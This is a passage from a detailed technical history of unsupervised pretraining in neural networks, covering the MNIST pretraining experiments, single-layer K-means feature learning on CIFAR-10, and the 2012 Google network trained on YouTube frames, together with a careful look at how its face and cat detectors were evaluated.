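Unlike the later recipe, this first version included the labels in the top layer's input, and fine-tuning improved the network as a model of images and labels together instead of directly reducing classification errors. Hinton and colleagues modeled the images because a label for one of ten digits carries only a few bits of information, while an image carries many more and so constrains many more weights.

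They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding a layer never lowers a particular lower bound on the log probability that the network assigns to the data. The proof requires exact maximum-likelihood training and is simplest when all the layers have the same size. In practice they used a faster approximation, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even with exact training, the guarantee covers only how well the network models images, so it does not ensure better classification.

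Bengio and colleagues tested the usual recipe with restricted Boltzmann machines and with plain autoencoders, and added a control that pretrained each layer on the labels. For the control, they trained each new layer as the hidden layer of a small classifier, then discarded the classifier's output layer. All the deep networks had three hidden layers, typically of 500 to 1,000 units, and got the same kind of fine-tuning on MNIST. In a second experiment, they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units.

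| Starting point | Test error | Training error, 20 top units | Test error, 20 top units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoders | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Layers pretrained on labels | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Random weights | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| Random weights, one hidden layer | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Without pretraining, the deep network did worse than the shallow one. Pretraining on labels helped, but less than pretraining without them. Bengio and colleagues suspected that a layer trained only as part of a small classifier discards information that a deeper network could have used. The autoencoders did well even though their layers did not get steadily narrower, so each could in theory have learned to copy its input. Weight decay and the training method may have prevented this.

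How much pretraining helped depends a good deal on the comparison. Bengio and colleagues got 1.9% error from a randomly initialized network with one hidden layer, but Hinton and colleagues cite 1.53% for a carefully trained one. Compared with the best-tuned alternatives, pretraining reduced error by about 0.3 percentage points.

Pretraining could also make results worse, as Bengio and colleagues found when they tried to predict the next month's return on cotton futures from past returns. A deep network with random starting weights had a test error of 43.0%, while one pretrained with input units designed for binary data had 45.0%. Input units suited to continuous values lowered the error to 35.8%, and mixing label information into the pretraining lowered it to 31.4%. Their explanation was that unlabeled data help only when the structure of the inputs is related to the answer. The shape of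 a digit largely determines its label, but the main patterns in past returns may have little to do with next month's return.

### Easier optimization or regularization

Why did pretraining help? Bengio and colleagues thought that it mainly made optimization easier: training started near a better solution and so reached a lower error. But in their first experiment every network, pretrained or not, fitted the training set almost perfectly, which is hard to square with that view. They proposed that the large top layers were covering up for badly trained lower layers, and cut the top layer to 20 units to find out. The randomly started network then did show a higher training error, as they had predicted. (Its test error, however, fell from 2.4% to 2.2%, which suggests that the larger network had also been overfitting.)

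The alternative is that pretraining acts as a regularizer, meaning that it restricts the solutions a network can reach so that the network does better on new data, even if it fits the training data less well. The two explanations predict opposite effects on training error. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested both on a much larger scale. They built networks with one to five hidden layers and pretrained them with either restricted Boltzmann machines or denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore deliberately corrupted parts of an input. For the main MNIST comparison, they trained each type of network from 400 random starting points.

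With pretraining, test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, then rose at five. Without it, error rose beyond two layers, results varied more between starting points as layers were added, and five-layer networks could not be trained.

Most of the further experiments on MNIST favored regularization:

- **Weight sizes.** Pretraining might help only because it makes the weights larger. Erhan and colleagues drew new random weights with the same distribution as the pretrained ones in each layer. With two hidden layers the average error was 1.69%, against 1.77% for ordinary random weights and 1.37% for real pretraining. The particular combination of weights matters, then, and not just their sizes.
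- **Training error.** Among networks with the same training cost, the pretrained ones had a lower test cost. With two or three hidden layers, pretraining did not generally lead to a lower training cost. With one layer it did, which fits the optimization view better.
- **Layer size.** Pretraining helped large layers but hurt small ones. A small network is already restricted, so a further restriction can do harm, while better optimization should not.
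- **The 20-unit layer again.** Bengio and colleagues had stopped training early, before the networks had fully converged. When Erhan and colleagues let it run on, the pretrained networks ended with the higher training error and the lower test error, which undercuts the main evidence for the optimization view.

Ordinary regularizers help less as the amount of training data grows. To test whether this is also true of pretraining, Erhan and colleagues distorted MNIST digits to create a practically endless supply of examples. The pretrained networks got 2.5 million updates without labels and then 7.5 million with labels, while the networks without pretraining got 10 million with labels. The advantage of pretraining did not shrink, and a one-layer network with pretraining had a lower error than one without it, even on the examples it had trained on. This looks like an optimization effect, although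 these runs used only one random starting point.

Erhan and colleagues tried to reconcile the findings through the idea of a basin of attraction, a region of possible weights from which training leads to the same solution. Weights grow during training, which makes it harder to leave a basin, so early examples have a lasting influence. Suppose that pretraining lands in basin R_k with probability π_k, and that the basin has volume v_k. One can then treat pretraining as a prior distribution over the weights θ:

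$$P(\theta)=\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\theta\in R_k]\,\frac{\pi_k}{v_k}$$

The same formula applies to a randomly initialized network, with different probabilities. The prior is flat inside each basin, so unlike weight decay it does not pull the weights toward any particular value during fine-tuning. It acts only through the choice of basin, and more data do not undo that choice. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real network, and Erhan and colleagues offered the formula only as an illustration.

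Erhan and colleagues tested the claim about early examples. Using a one-layer network and 10 million examples, they replaced one million at a time with ten different random draws and measured how much the trained network's outputs changed. The first examples mattered more than those in the middle, and pretraining reduced their influence. This supports the account but doesn't prove that basins are the mechanism. The evidence available in 2010 favored regularization as the explanation for the results on ordinary-sized data sets, but the results on the very large one suggested that optimization also played a role. All of these experiments used digits or simple shapes, and they acknowledged that other data might lead to different conclusions.

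### One layer of K-means

Most pretraining research had gone into new algorithms for learning a layer. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) held the rest of the system fixed and compared four simple algorithms: sparse autoencoders, sparse restricted Boltzmann machines, K-means and Gaussian mixtures. The main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes.

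Each algorithm learned its features from small patches that had been adjusted for brightness and contrast and, in some runs, whitened. The program then computed the features at regularly spaced positions across each labeled image and summed them within each quarter of the image. With 1,600 features, this gave the linear classifier 6,400 numbers per image. The program used no second layer and did not fine-tune the features.

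K-means groups the patches into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, the centroid. In the "hard" encoding, the feature for the nearest centroid is 1 and all others are 0. The "triangle" encoding is more graded:

$$f_k(x)=\max(0,\ \mu-z_k)$$

Here z_k is the distance from the patch to centroid k, and μ is the average distance to all the centroids. For example, if three centroids lie at distances 2, 4 and 6, the features are 2, 0 and 0. In practice, about half the features are zero for a given patch.

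| Method on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 37.3% |
| K-means, hard encoding | 68.6% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% |
| K-means, triangle encoding | 77.9% |
| K-means, triangle encoding, 4,000 features | 79.6% |

The learned methods used 1,600 features except in the last row. The best earlier result that Coates and colleagues list is 78.9%, from a two-layer convolutional deep belief network. Gaussian mixtures have no test score because they were extremely slow to train with more than 800 components. A blogger called the work "The Deep Learning Killer" in *NIPS 2010* (2010).

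Coates and colleagues concluded that whitening, many features and dense sampling could matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. Accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,600. Spacing the patches 2 pixels apart instead of 1 lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, and spacing them 4 pixels apart lowered it by at least 5. With patches 6 pixels wide, a spacing of 1 gives 729 positions per image, while a spacing of 2 gives only 196. The learning algorithm hardly mattered on NORB, a set of toy photographs, where all the algorithms scored between 96.2% and 97.0% with 1,600 features.

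The case for whitening is weaker than their summary suggests. Whitening was crucial for the clustering methods, but its effect on sparse autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines was unclear. On CIFAR-10, the 4.5-point gap between the sparse autoencoder and triangle K-means is also about as large as the effect of a coarser spacing. But those two methods differ in encoding as well as learning algorithm. The two K-means rows with 1,600 features differ only in encoding, and they are more than 9 points apart.

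### Encoding against training

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the two steps by taking filters from one method and computing the features with another. They found that patches picked at random from the training images could replace learned filters without loss. *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, 2012) gives a fuller set of combinations. The "soft threshold" in the table multiplies a patch by a filter, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. It repeats this with the filter's sign reversed, giving two features per filter.

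| Source of the 1,600 filters | Method's own encoding | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | – | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random image patches | – | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.9% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 74.1% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| K-means (spherical version) | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Sparse coding | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

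These are cross-validation accuracies on the CIFAR-10 training set. Sparse coding looks far better than K-means when it uses its own encoding, but the gap disappears when both use the same one. Filters of random numbers score lower than the others, so the filters should resemble the data. Beyond that, learning them added little accuracy. On the test set, random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1%, and 6,000 K-means filters reached 81.5%.

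The soft threshold did worse than sparse coding when labels were scarce. On STL-10, which has 100 labeled images per class in each training set, sparse coding as the encoder gave 59.0% and the soft threshold 54.9%, both with random patches as filters. Coates cautions that all these comparisons use a single layer and might not hold for deeper networks. Early gains from depth were modest. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng stacked several layers of K-means without fine-tuning and reached 82.0% on CIFAR-10, half a point above the best single layer.

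### Choosing a method in 2011

In 2011, practitioners had good reason to pretrain a deep sigmoid network on data like handwritten digits if the layers were large and the inputs were informative about the labels. For small photographs, it made sense to start with one layer of K-means, or even random patches, with a good encoder, closely spaced patches and as many features as the computer could handle. Sparse coding took more computing time but was worth using when labels were scarce.

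Sparse autoencoders needed more tuning than K-means and did worse on CIFAR-10, so there was little reason to choose them for accuracy. With far more data and several layers, they might still learn something that these small experiments could not reveal. A high classification score would be poor evidence of that, because a classifier can also do well on untrained features. Researchers would have to test a unit directly to find out whether it had learned to detect a face.

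## Training the 2012 network on ten million YouTube frames

Most earlier experiments on learned features used pictures about 32 pixels wide. Le and colleagues used larger images, a larger network and more computing power to find out whether detectors for whole objects would appear.

### The frames

To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers took only one random frame from each of ten million YouTube videos. Each frame was a color image of 200 by 200 pixels, about 39 times as many pixels as in a 32-by-32 image. They whitened the frames before training.

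To estimate how common faces were, the researchers cut 100,000 patches of 60 by 60 pixels from the frames and ran a face detector on them from OpenCV, a free computer vision library. It found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches. The share of frames with a face could well be higher, because each patch covers only 9% of a frame. Even if only 1% of the ten million frames contained a face, the training data would include 100,000 such frames.

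An earlier network had learned a face detector without labels, but its training pictures were aligned and all showed faces. Le and colleagues considered this a degree of supervision, since someone had to choose the pictures. Random YouTube frames mostly avoid this problem, but they are still not a neutral sample of the visual world, because people choose what to film and often film people and cats.

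### One stage, repeated three times

The network consists of three stages with the same structure, and each stage has three layers.

Each unit in the first layer is a filter that outputs a weighted sum of an 18-by-18-pixel square. The layer has no sigmoid, so the output is linear in the input and can be negative. The units form eight grids, called maps, that each cover the whole frame, so eight different filters cover every position.

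The second layer performs L2 pooling. Each unit squares the filter outputs in a 5 by 5 neighborhood of one map, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The neighborhoods overlap, and the pooling weights are all equal and stay fixed during training.

The third layer normalizes local contrast. If h is the output of a pooling unit, the layer first subtracts a weighted average of the nearby pooling outputs hₙ, from all eight maps, and then divides by a measure of how strongly the results vary in that area:

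$$g=h-\sum_n G_n h_n,\qquad y=\frac{g}{\max\big\{0.01,\ \sqrt{\sum_n G_n\, g_n^2}\big\}}$$

The weights Gₙ follow a bell curve, so closer units count more. The floor of 0.01 prevents division by a number close to zero. If the contrast of the input doubles, the filter outputs, the pooled outputs and the divisor all double, so y stays the same unless the floor applies. Because of the subtraction, a unit's final output can be negative, although a pooled output never is. A positive value means the unit is more active than its surroundings.

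The result is again a kind of image, with eight channels instead of the frame's three color channels. The second stage takes this as input, and the third stage takes the output of the second. Le and colleagues count nine layers in total, but training adjusts weights only in the three filter layers.

### A billion weights from unshared filters

A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same filter at every position. Le and colleagues gave each position its own filters, which is why the network is so large. The table shows the approximate number of filter weights, assuming neighboring filters are one pixel apart and all windows stay within the image.

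| Stage | Filter positions | Weights per filter | Total, unshared | Total, if shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 × 183 | 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 | 260 million | 7,776 |
| 2 | 158 × 158 | 18 × 18 × 8 = 2,592 | 518 million | 20,736 |
| 3 | 133 × 133 | 18 × 18 × 8 = 2,592 | 367 million | 20,736 |

The unshared filters add up to about 1.14 billion weights, close to the 1.15 billion parameters that Le and colleagues give in their conference slides. With shared filters, the same layout would need fewer than 50,000 weights. On the same assumptions, the top layer has 125,000 units, each covering a window of 76 by 76 pixels. A face unit therefore detects faces in only one part of the frame. Detecting them in another part requires a separate unit, which has to learn from the faces that appear there.

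In *Tiled convolutional neural networks* (2010), Le, Ngiam and colleagues had given the main reason for not sharing filters across positions, despite the drawbacks. If a pooling unit combines copies of one filter at neighboring positions, its output changes little when the pattern shifts, but it can't tolerate other kinds of change. If the neighboring filters can differ, the unit can combine other variations, such as slightly rotated or enlarged versions of a pattern. Le and colleagues also considered unshared filters more biologically plausible, since the brain has no obvious way to copy connections from one place to another.

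The 2010 experiments compared full sharing with several looser schemes, using held-out images to choose among them, and the results were mixed. On NORB, a set of toy photographs, the best network without fine-tuning shared its filters fully and scored 94.5%. With fine-tuning, the best one shared filters only between every second position and scored 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, full sharing did best among the single-layer networks, though it had an advantage because it sped up training enough to try more maps. The 2012 network gave up sharing altogether, in the hope that much more data would make up for the extra weights.

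### The training objective

Each stage learns by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\big\|W_2W_1^{T}x^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j\big(W_1^{T}x^{(i)}\big)^2}\Big)$$

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stage's input for frame i, which is the frame itself in the first stage and the previous stage's output in the other two. W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of filter outputs, and W₂ reconstructs the input from them. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. It depends on the filter outputs before pooling, so the stage does not have to reconstruct its input from the pooled values, which have lost some detail.

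The second term is the sparsity penalty. Hⱼ holds the fixed weights of pooling unit j, and the square applies to each filter output separately. Each square root is the output of a pooling unit, except for the small constant ε, which keeps the slope finite when all the filters in a pool output zero. The penalty is therefore the sum of all pooled activations. Le and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.1.

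Le and colleagues describe the model as a sparse autoencoder, which it is in a broad sense, but it differs a good deal from the version in Ng's lecture notes. Its filter units are linear, its penalty acts on pools of filters instead of single units, and it has no target for average activation, KL-based or otherwise. Le and colleagues also give the model's exact name, reconstruction topographic independent component analysis.

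### Where the objective came from

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds filters whose outputs are as independent of one another as possible. For images, this usually means filters whose outputs are close to zero most of the time. To keep the filters from shrinking to zero or all becoming the same, standard ICA requires each one to have length 1 and to be at right angles to all the others. There can then be no more filters than input values, because an n-dimensional space has at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. ICA also requires accurately whitened data. For gray images of 200 by 200 pixels, exact whitening involves decomposing a 40,000 by 40,000 matrix.

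Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced this requirement with a reconstruction error in 2011. They used the same weights W for encoding and decoding, so the error for an input x is the squared length of Ax, where A = WWᵀ − I and I is the identity matrix. On whitened data the average of xxᵀ is I, which gives

$$\text{average of }\|Ax\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\big(A\,I\,A^{T}\big)=\text{sum of the squared entries of }A$$

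The error is zero exactly when WWᵀ = I. If there are as many filters as inputs, this is the old requirement that filters be at right angles to each other and have length 1. Unlike the old requirement, WWᵀ = I can also hold when there are more filters than inputs. With six times as many filters as inputs, the new version trained in one hour, compared with two days for an earlier method.

The word "topographic" refers to the pools. In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) observed that the components ICA finds in real data are often not independent. Two filter outputs can be uncorrelated and still tend to be large at the same time. For example, let s₁ = z₁σ and s₂ = z₂σ, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and average zero, and σ is a shared strength that varies from image to image. When s₁ is large, σ is probably large too, so s₂ is probably far from zero,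 but knowing s₁ doesn't help predict the sign of s₂. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore arranged the filters on a grid so that those with this kind of dependence end up close together.

In 2012, Le and colleagues also let the encoding weights W₁ and decoding weights W₂ differ, which they found gave better features and made the work easier to divide among machines. Separate weights create the same problem as a plain L1 penalty: training can shrink W₁ and enlarge W₂ to match, which lowers the penalty without making the features sparser. This is impossible with a single set of weights. The 2011 method limited the length of the filters when there were more filters than inputs, but Le and colleagues mention no such limit in the 2012 paper. Rescaling the weights would hardly affect the next stage, since contrast normalization cancels most changes of scale, but it means that little can be inferred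 from λ = 0.1 about how sparse the trained network was.

### Why the penalty groups similar filters

Suppose a stage has only four filters. V₁ and V₂ detect vertical edges at slightly different positions, and H₁ and H₂ do the same for horizontal edges. A vertical edge gives both V filters an output of 1 and both H filters an output of 0, and a horizontal edge does the reverse. There are two pools of two filters each. Leaving out ε and λ, the penalty depends on how the filters are distributed:

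| Pools | Penalty for a vertical edge | Penalty for a horizontal edge |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ with V₂, H₁ with H₂ | √(1² + 1²) + 0 = 1.41 | 0 + √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 |
| V₁ with H₁, V₂ with H₂ | √(1² + 0²) + √(1² + 0²) = 2 | √(0² + 1²) + √(0² + 1²) = 2 |

Both arrangements have the same filters and the same reconstruction error, but the first has a lower penalty. An ordinary L1 penalty on the individual filters would be 2 in every case, so it would not favor either one. The pools are fixed, so training changes the weights until the filters in a pool respond to the same images. In *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues trained 400 filters with a similar penalty and overlapping pools. Neighboring filters came out as similar edges, with position and orientation changing gradually across the grid.

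When similar filters share a pool, small changes in the image affect the pooled output less. In *Tera-scale deep learning*, a talk on this work, Le (2012) gives the example of two filters that detect the same edge at two places. An edge at the first place gives outputs of 1 and 0, and an edge at the second gives 0 and 1. The pooled output is √(1 + 0) = 1 in both cases.

The penalty is lower when filters in the same pool are active on the same images, whether or not the filters look alike. Edge filters that are active together usually do look alike. In the later stages, a pool might also combine different patterns that often occur together. The objective does not refer to objects or reward a unit for separating faces from everything else, so a face detector could arise only as a by-product of sparse reconstruction.

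Le and colleagues trained all three stages at the same time, minimizing the sum of their objectives, rather than greedily one after another as in the 2006 pretraining recipe. They chose the sizes partly to fit the available computers. In a separate *Appendix* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues report that varying the filter width from 12 to 20 pixels and the number of maps from 6 to 10 made little difference to the face results.

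### A thousand machines

*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the software, DistBelief, in detail. DistBelief divided the work in two ways.

First, it split each copy of the network among 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. For example, one machine held the weights for the left side of the image, and another held those for the center. Because each filter covers only a small area, machines had to exchange activations only near the borders between their areas. Networks without this local structure gain much less speed from being split. Dean and colleagues found that a fully connected speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, where it was only 2.2 times as fast as on one.

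Second, Le and colleagues divided the frames into five portions and ran a separate copy of the network on each. The five copies together used 845 machines. A further group of machines, the parameter servers, stored the current weights in 256 parts. In the simplest version, each copy repeats the following steps:

1. Fetch the current weights from the parameter servers.
2. Compute the slope of the cost for every weight on a batch of 100 frames.
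3. Send the slopes to the servers, which adjust the weights at once.

One pass through all ten million frames takes 100,000 batches of 100 frames, or 20,000 batches for each of the five copies. A copy can also reduce traffic by fetching weights and sending slopes only every few batches.

The copies do not wait for one another, so a slow or broken machine delays only its own copy, but each copy's slopes are slightly out of date when they arrive. If all five copies run at the same speed, the other four will each have changed the weights about once in the meantime. Dean and colleagues admitted that little theory showed this was safe for deep networks, but found that it worked remarkably well in practice. To keep training stable, they recommended starting with a single copy before adding the others, and giving each weight its own step size, which shrinks as its past slopes add up.

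The penalty suited this arrangement because it is a sum over frames, so each copy of the network could compute its share from its own batch. A KL target is harder to use with small batches because it depends on average activations, which are unreliable when computed from few frames.

Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total, according to the paper. Le and colleagues' slides and Le's longer talk both give one week, and the talk also gives 2,000 machines. Dean and colleagues say they did not use graphics processors (GPUs), which were already popular for smaller networks, because a GPU typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and training slowed badly when a network did not fit. Other researchers soon found a cheaper way to train networks of this size on GPUs.

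### The story in the press

The work became famous through a New York Times article of June 25, 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012). The article reported that Google's network had examined ten million YouTube images and "looked for cats". It quoted Jeff Dean, who led the project with Ng, as saying that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat".

Dean was right that nobody had told the network during training which frames contained cats, but "invented the concept" is a generous description of the result. The network had no output that meant "cat", so the researchers had to search for a unit that responded to cats. They had first found a unit selective for faces, then chose cats and human bodies as further categories because both are common on YouTube. For cats, they assembled 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, and looked for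 the unit in the trained network that best separated the two groups. That unit was right about 75% of the time, on a test where always answering "no" scores about 65%.

The article's headline also refers to 16,000 computers instead of the paper's 16,000 processor cores, and Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* repeated the mistake. Markoff wrote that the network had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier systems on a list of 20,000 objects. The paper reports a relative improvement of 70%, which the network achieved after further training on labeled images.

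Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week. The network actually received single still frames, without motion or order in time. Ng was more careful in the *New York Times*, where he called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful" and said he suspected that the right algorithm was still missing. The paper on the network notes that the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as the network.

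The training frames were not selected for cats. X's *Brain*, a later page from the Google laboratory where the project began, wrongly states that the team fed the network thumbnails "of cats". If that were true, the choice of pictures would have supplied the category, and the result would be much less interesting.

The paper's reputation lasted among researchers too. In 2022, ten years after Le and colleagues presented the work at ICML, the conference gave it an honorable mention for its Test of Time Award.

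## Testing whether a unit detects faces or cats

After training, it was not known what any of the network's roughly 125,000 top-layer units responded to. To find out whether one had become a face detector, Le and colleagues showed the network labeled pictures and searched for the unit whose activation best separated faces from everything else. They used the labels to choose which unit to describe in the paper, but not to train the network.

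### Choosing a unit and a threshold

The face test used 37,000 images. Of these, 13,026 were photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection for research on face recognition. The other 23,974 were "distractors", a random sample from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs of objects. The researchers resized the images to fit the window that a top-layer unit sees, so no unit had to find a small face somewhere in a large frame. For each unit, they then took these steps:

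1. Record the unit's activation on the test images and note the lowest and highest values.
2. Place 20 equally spaced thresholds between those two values.
3. For each threshold, count an image as a face if the activation is above it, and calculate the percentage of images that this rule gets right.
4. Keep the best of the 20 percentages.

The reported result, the best-unit accuracy, is the highest accuracy that any single unit reached. With a threshold near its maximum activation, even a useless unit answers "no" to almost every image, which is correct for 23,974 of the 37,000 images, or 64.8%. The effective baseline is therefore 64.8%, not 50%.

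Some of the distractors probably contained faces, since many ImageNet photographs include people and Le and colleagues do not mention removing those images. A unit's response to one of those faces was counted as an error, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too low.

Of the 28,409 images in the cat test, 10,000 were cat pictures from a dataset for detecting cat heads, and the rest were random ImageNet pictures. For human bodies, the researchers took 13,026 positive and 23,974 negative examples from a benchmark for detecting pedestrians. The benchmark's black-and-white images came in pairs from a stereo camera, and the researchers kept only the left image of each pair. About 35% of the images in each set are positive, so always answering "no" scores 64.8% in all three tests. The names of the units are a little broader than the tests, which required the "body" unit to recognize pedestrians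 and the "cat" unit to recognize cat faces.

### Accuracy of the best units

| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit, first layer only | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| K-means | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Deep autoencoder, three layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
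| Deep autoencoder, six layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Best unit, trained without contrast normalization | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit, full trained network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The paper reports these results in two tables and in the text, with differences too small to matter. One table has 76.8% for bodies and 74.6% for cats, while the other table and the text have the figures shown here. For the best linear filter on cats, the text has 67.2% instead of 67.8%.

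The trained network came first in every test, but its lead over a baseline of always answering "no" varied a lot. The face unit corrected about 48% of that baseline's errors, the body unit 34% and the cat unit 28%.

The linear filters are a simple but demanding comparison. Le and colleagues cut 100,000 random patches from the training frames, each the size of a test image, and measured how closely each test image matched each patch by the cosine, which is the sum of the products of corresponding pixel values divided by the product of the two images' lengths. They then searched over patches and 20 thresholds, as they had searched over units. A patch that happens to show a face can serve as a crude face template. If nearly 3% of the patches contained faces, as in the earlier check of the training data, the search included almost 3,000 such templates.

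The best patch beat all three other learning methods on faces. Each of those methods ran on 1,000 machines for three days, and Le and colleagues tuned them as far as resources allowed. K-means was still at a disadvantage, because it used images of only 40 by 40 pixels and its 30,000 centroids gave the search fewer candidates. The autoencoders, which had local connections and sigmoid units, were less accurate on faces and bodies with six layers than with three, so extra depth alone did not produce better detectors.

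Removing contrast normalization lowered the best face unit's score by 3.2 percentage points, the best body unit's by 4.9 and the best cat unit's by 5.5. The cat unit's lead over the best linear filter shrank from 7 points to 1.5. Much of that lead therefore depended on a fixed processing step that the designers had built in, although the step worked only in combination with the learned filters.

### From accuracy to hit rate

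An accuracy of 75% does not mean that the unit finds 75% of cats. Accuracy combines the hit rate h, the share of cats that the unit catches, with the false-alarm rate f, the share of other images that it wrongly reports as cats. If p is the share of cats in the test set, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,h+(1-p)(1-f),\qquad h=\frac{\text{accuracy}-(1-p)(1-f)}{p}$$

Le and colleagues published histograms of the activations but no hit or false-alarm rates, so f has to be assumed. With f = 10%, the face unit's hit rate is (0.817 − 0.648 × 0.90)/0.352, or about 66%. The cat unit's is (0.748 − 0.648 × 0.90)/0.352, or about 47%, so it misses more than half of the cats.

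The test set also has a far higher proportion of cats than most image collections. If only 1% of 10,000 images contained a cat, the unit would detect 47 of the 100 cat images. It would also give false alarms for 10% of the other 9,900 images, or 990. Only 47 of its 1,037 detections, about 4.5%, would be correct, compared with about 72% in the test set at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Faces caught | Bodies caught | Cats caught | Correct cat alarms if 1% of images hold a cat |
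|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 43% | 38% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 66% | 52% | 47% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 85% | 71% | 65% | 3.2% |

The 10% assumption is reasonable. If the activations for cats and for other images followed bell curves of equal width, the most accurate threshold would give a false-alarm rate of about 13% for the cat unit. The same reasoning gives about 11% for the face unit. One could also raise the threshold when cats are rare, which would reduce false alarms but miss more cats.

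The unit still carries information about cats. In the example, an alarm raises the probability of a cat from 1% to 4.5%, but that is still far too low for someone to use the unit to find cats on YouTube. Units in later networks had similar problems. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports that the most selective units in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both.

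### Selection on the test images

Le and colleagues kept the test images out of training, but they used the same images to choose the unit and its threshold and to measure its accuracy. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for researchers, calls this kind of procedure circular analysis, or "double dipping". The best of many candidates tends to score well partly by chance. The usual remedy is to choose the unit and threshold on half of the images and measure accuracy on the other half.

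Luck probably raised the best unit's measured accuracy only slightly, because the test set was large. For a single unit and threshold with a true accuracy of about 82%, the accuracy measured on 37,000 randomly chosen images has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The search covered about 125,000 units and 20 thresholds, or 2.5 million combinations. If all of them were equally accurate and independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about five standard deviations too high, or one percentage point. The actual error is probably smaller, because most units were much less accurate than the best one.

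The untrained network is a more direct check. It had the same architecture but random weights, and the researchers searched it the same way on the same images. Its best units scored only 67.0% for faces, 66.5% for bodies and 66.0% for cats. Training therefore added 14.7, 10.2 and 8.8 points, which the search alone cannot explain. The untrained face unit still beat always answering "no" by 2.2 points, which is too much to be luck. If activations were unrelated to the labels, a search of this size would be expected to gain less than 0.1 point. Some random units must have responded to a real difference between the face pictures and the distractors, perhaps in brightness or layout.

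Le and colleagues report results for three categories, all of them successful. They may have tried many others and left out the failures, but they had a sensible reason for choosing bodies and cats, which are common in the training frames. The gains are also large enough that a few unreported failures would not make the three successes doubtful. The results do not show that the network had a unit for every common object, because the researchers picked the categories most likely to work and do not mention testing rarer ones.

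### Faces and distractors from different collections

The face pictures all came from one collection and the distractors from another. A unit could therefore score well by responding to something other than faces, such as a typical background or a style of photography. The same problem affects the cat test.

Networks can easily detect differences between image collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that networks identified which of three large collections a new picture came from 84.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Accuracy was still about 78% when the labels were used to train only a final linear layer. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified pictures from a face dataset far better than chance using only a 20-by-20-pixel piece of each picture's top left corner, which showed no face.

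Those networks learned from labels how to tell the pictures apart, whereas Le and colleagues used labels only to pick a unit and a threshold. This greatly reduced the opportunity to exploit such differences but did not remove it. The untrained network is of limited help in ruling this out, because a trained unit may respond to a background or style that random units miss.

The body test avoids most of the problem of differences between collections, because its positive and negative examples came from the same benchmark. The best body unit beat the best linear filter by 8.6 points, a larger margin than for faces (7.7) or cats (7.0). If those differences had produced most of the face and cat results, the margin should have been smaller for bodies.

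### Training without faces

As a further control for faces, Le and colleagues ran OpenCV's face detector over the training frames, removed every frame in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit then scored 72.5%, slightly less than the best linear filter.

Removing faces from the YouTube frames eliminated 9.2 of the 14.7 points that training had added. The original unit seems to have depended heavily on faces, or at least on things that usually appear with them. If it had mainly responded to the backgrounds or style of the face collection, removing faces from the frames should have made little difference.

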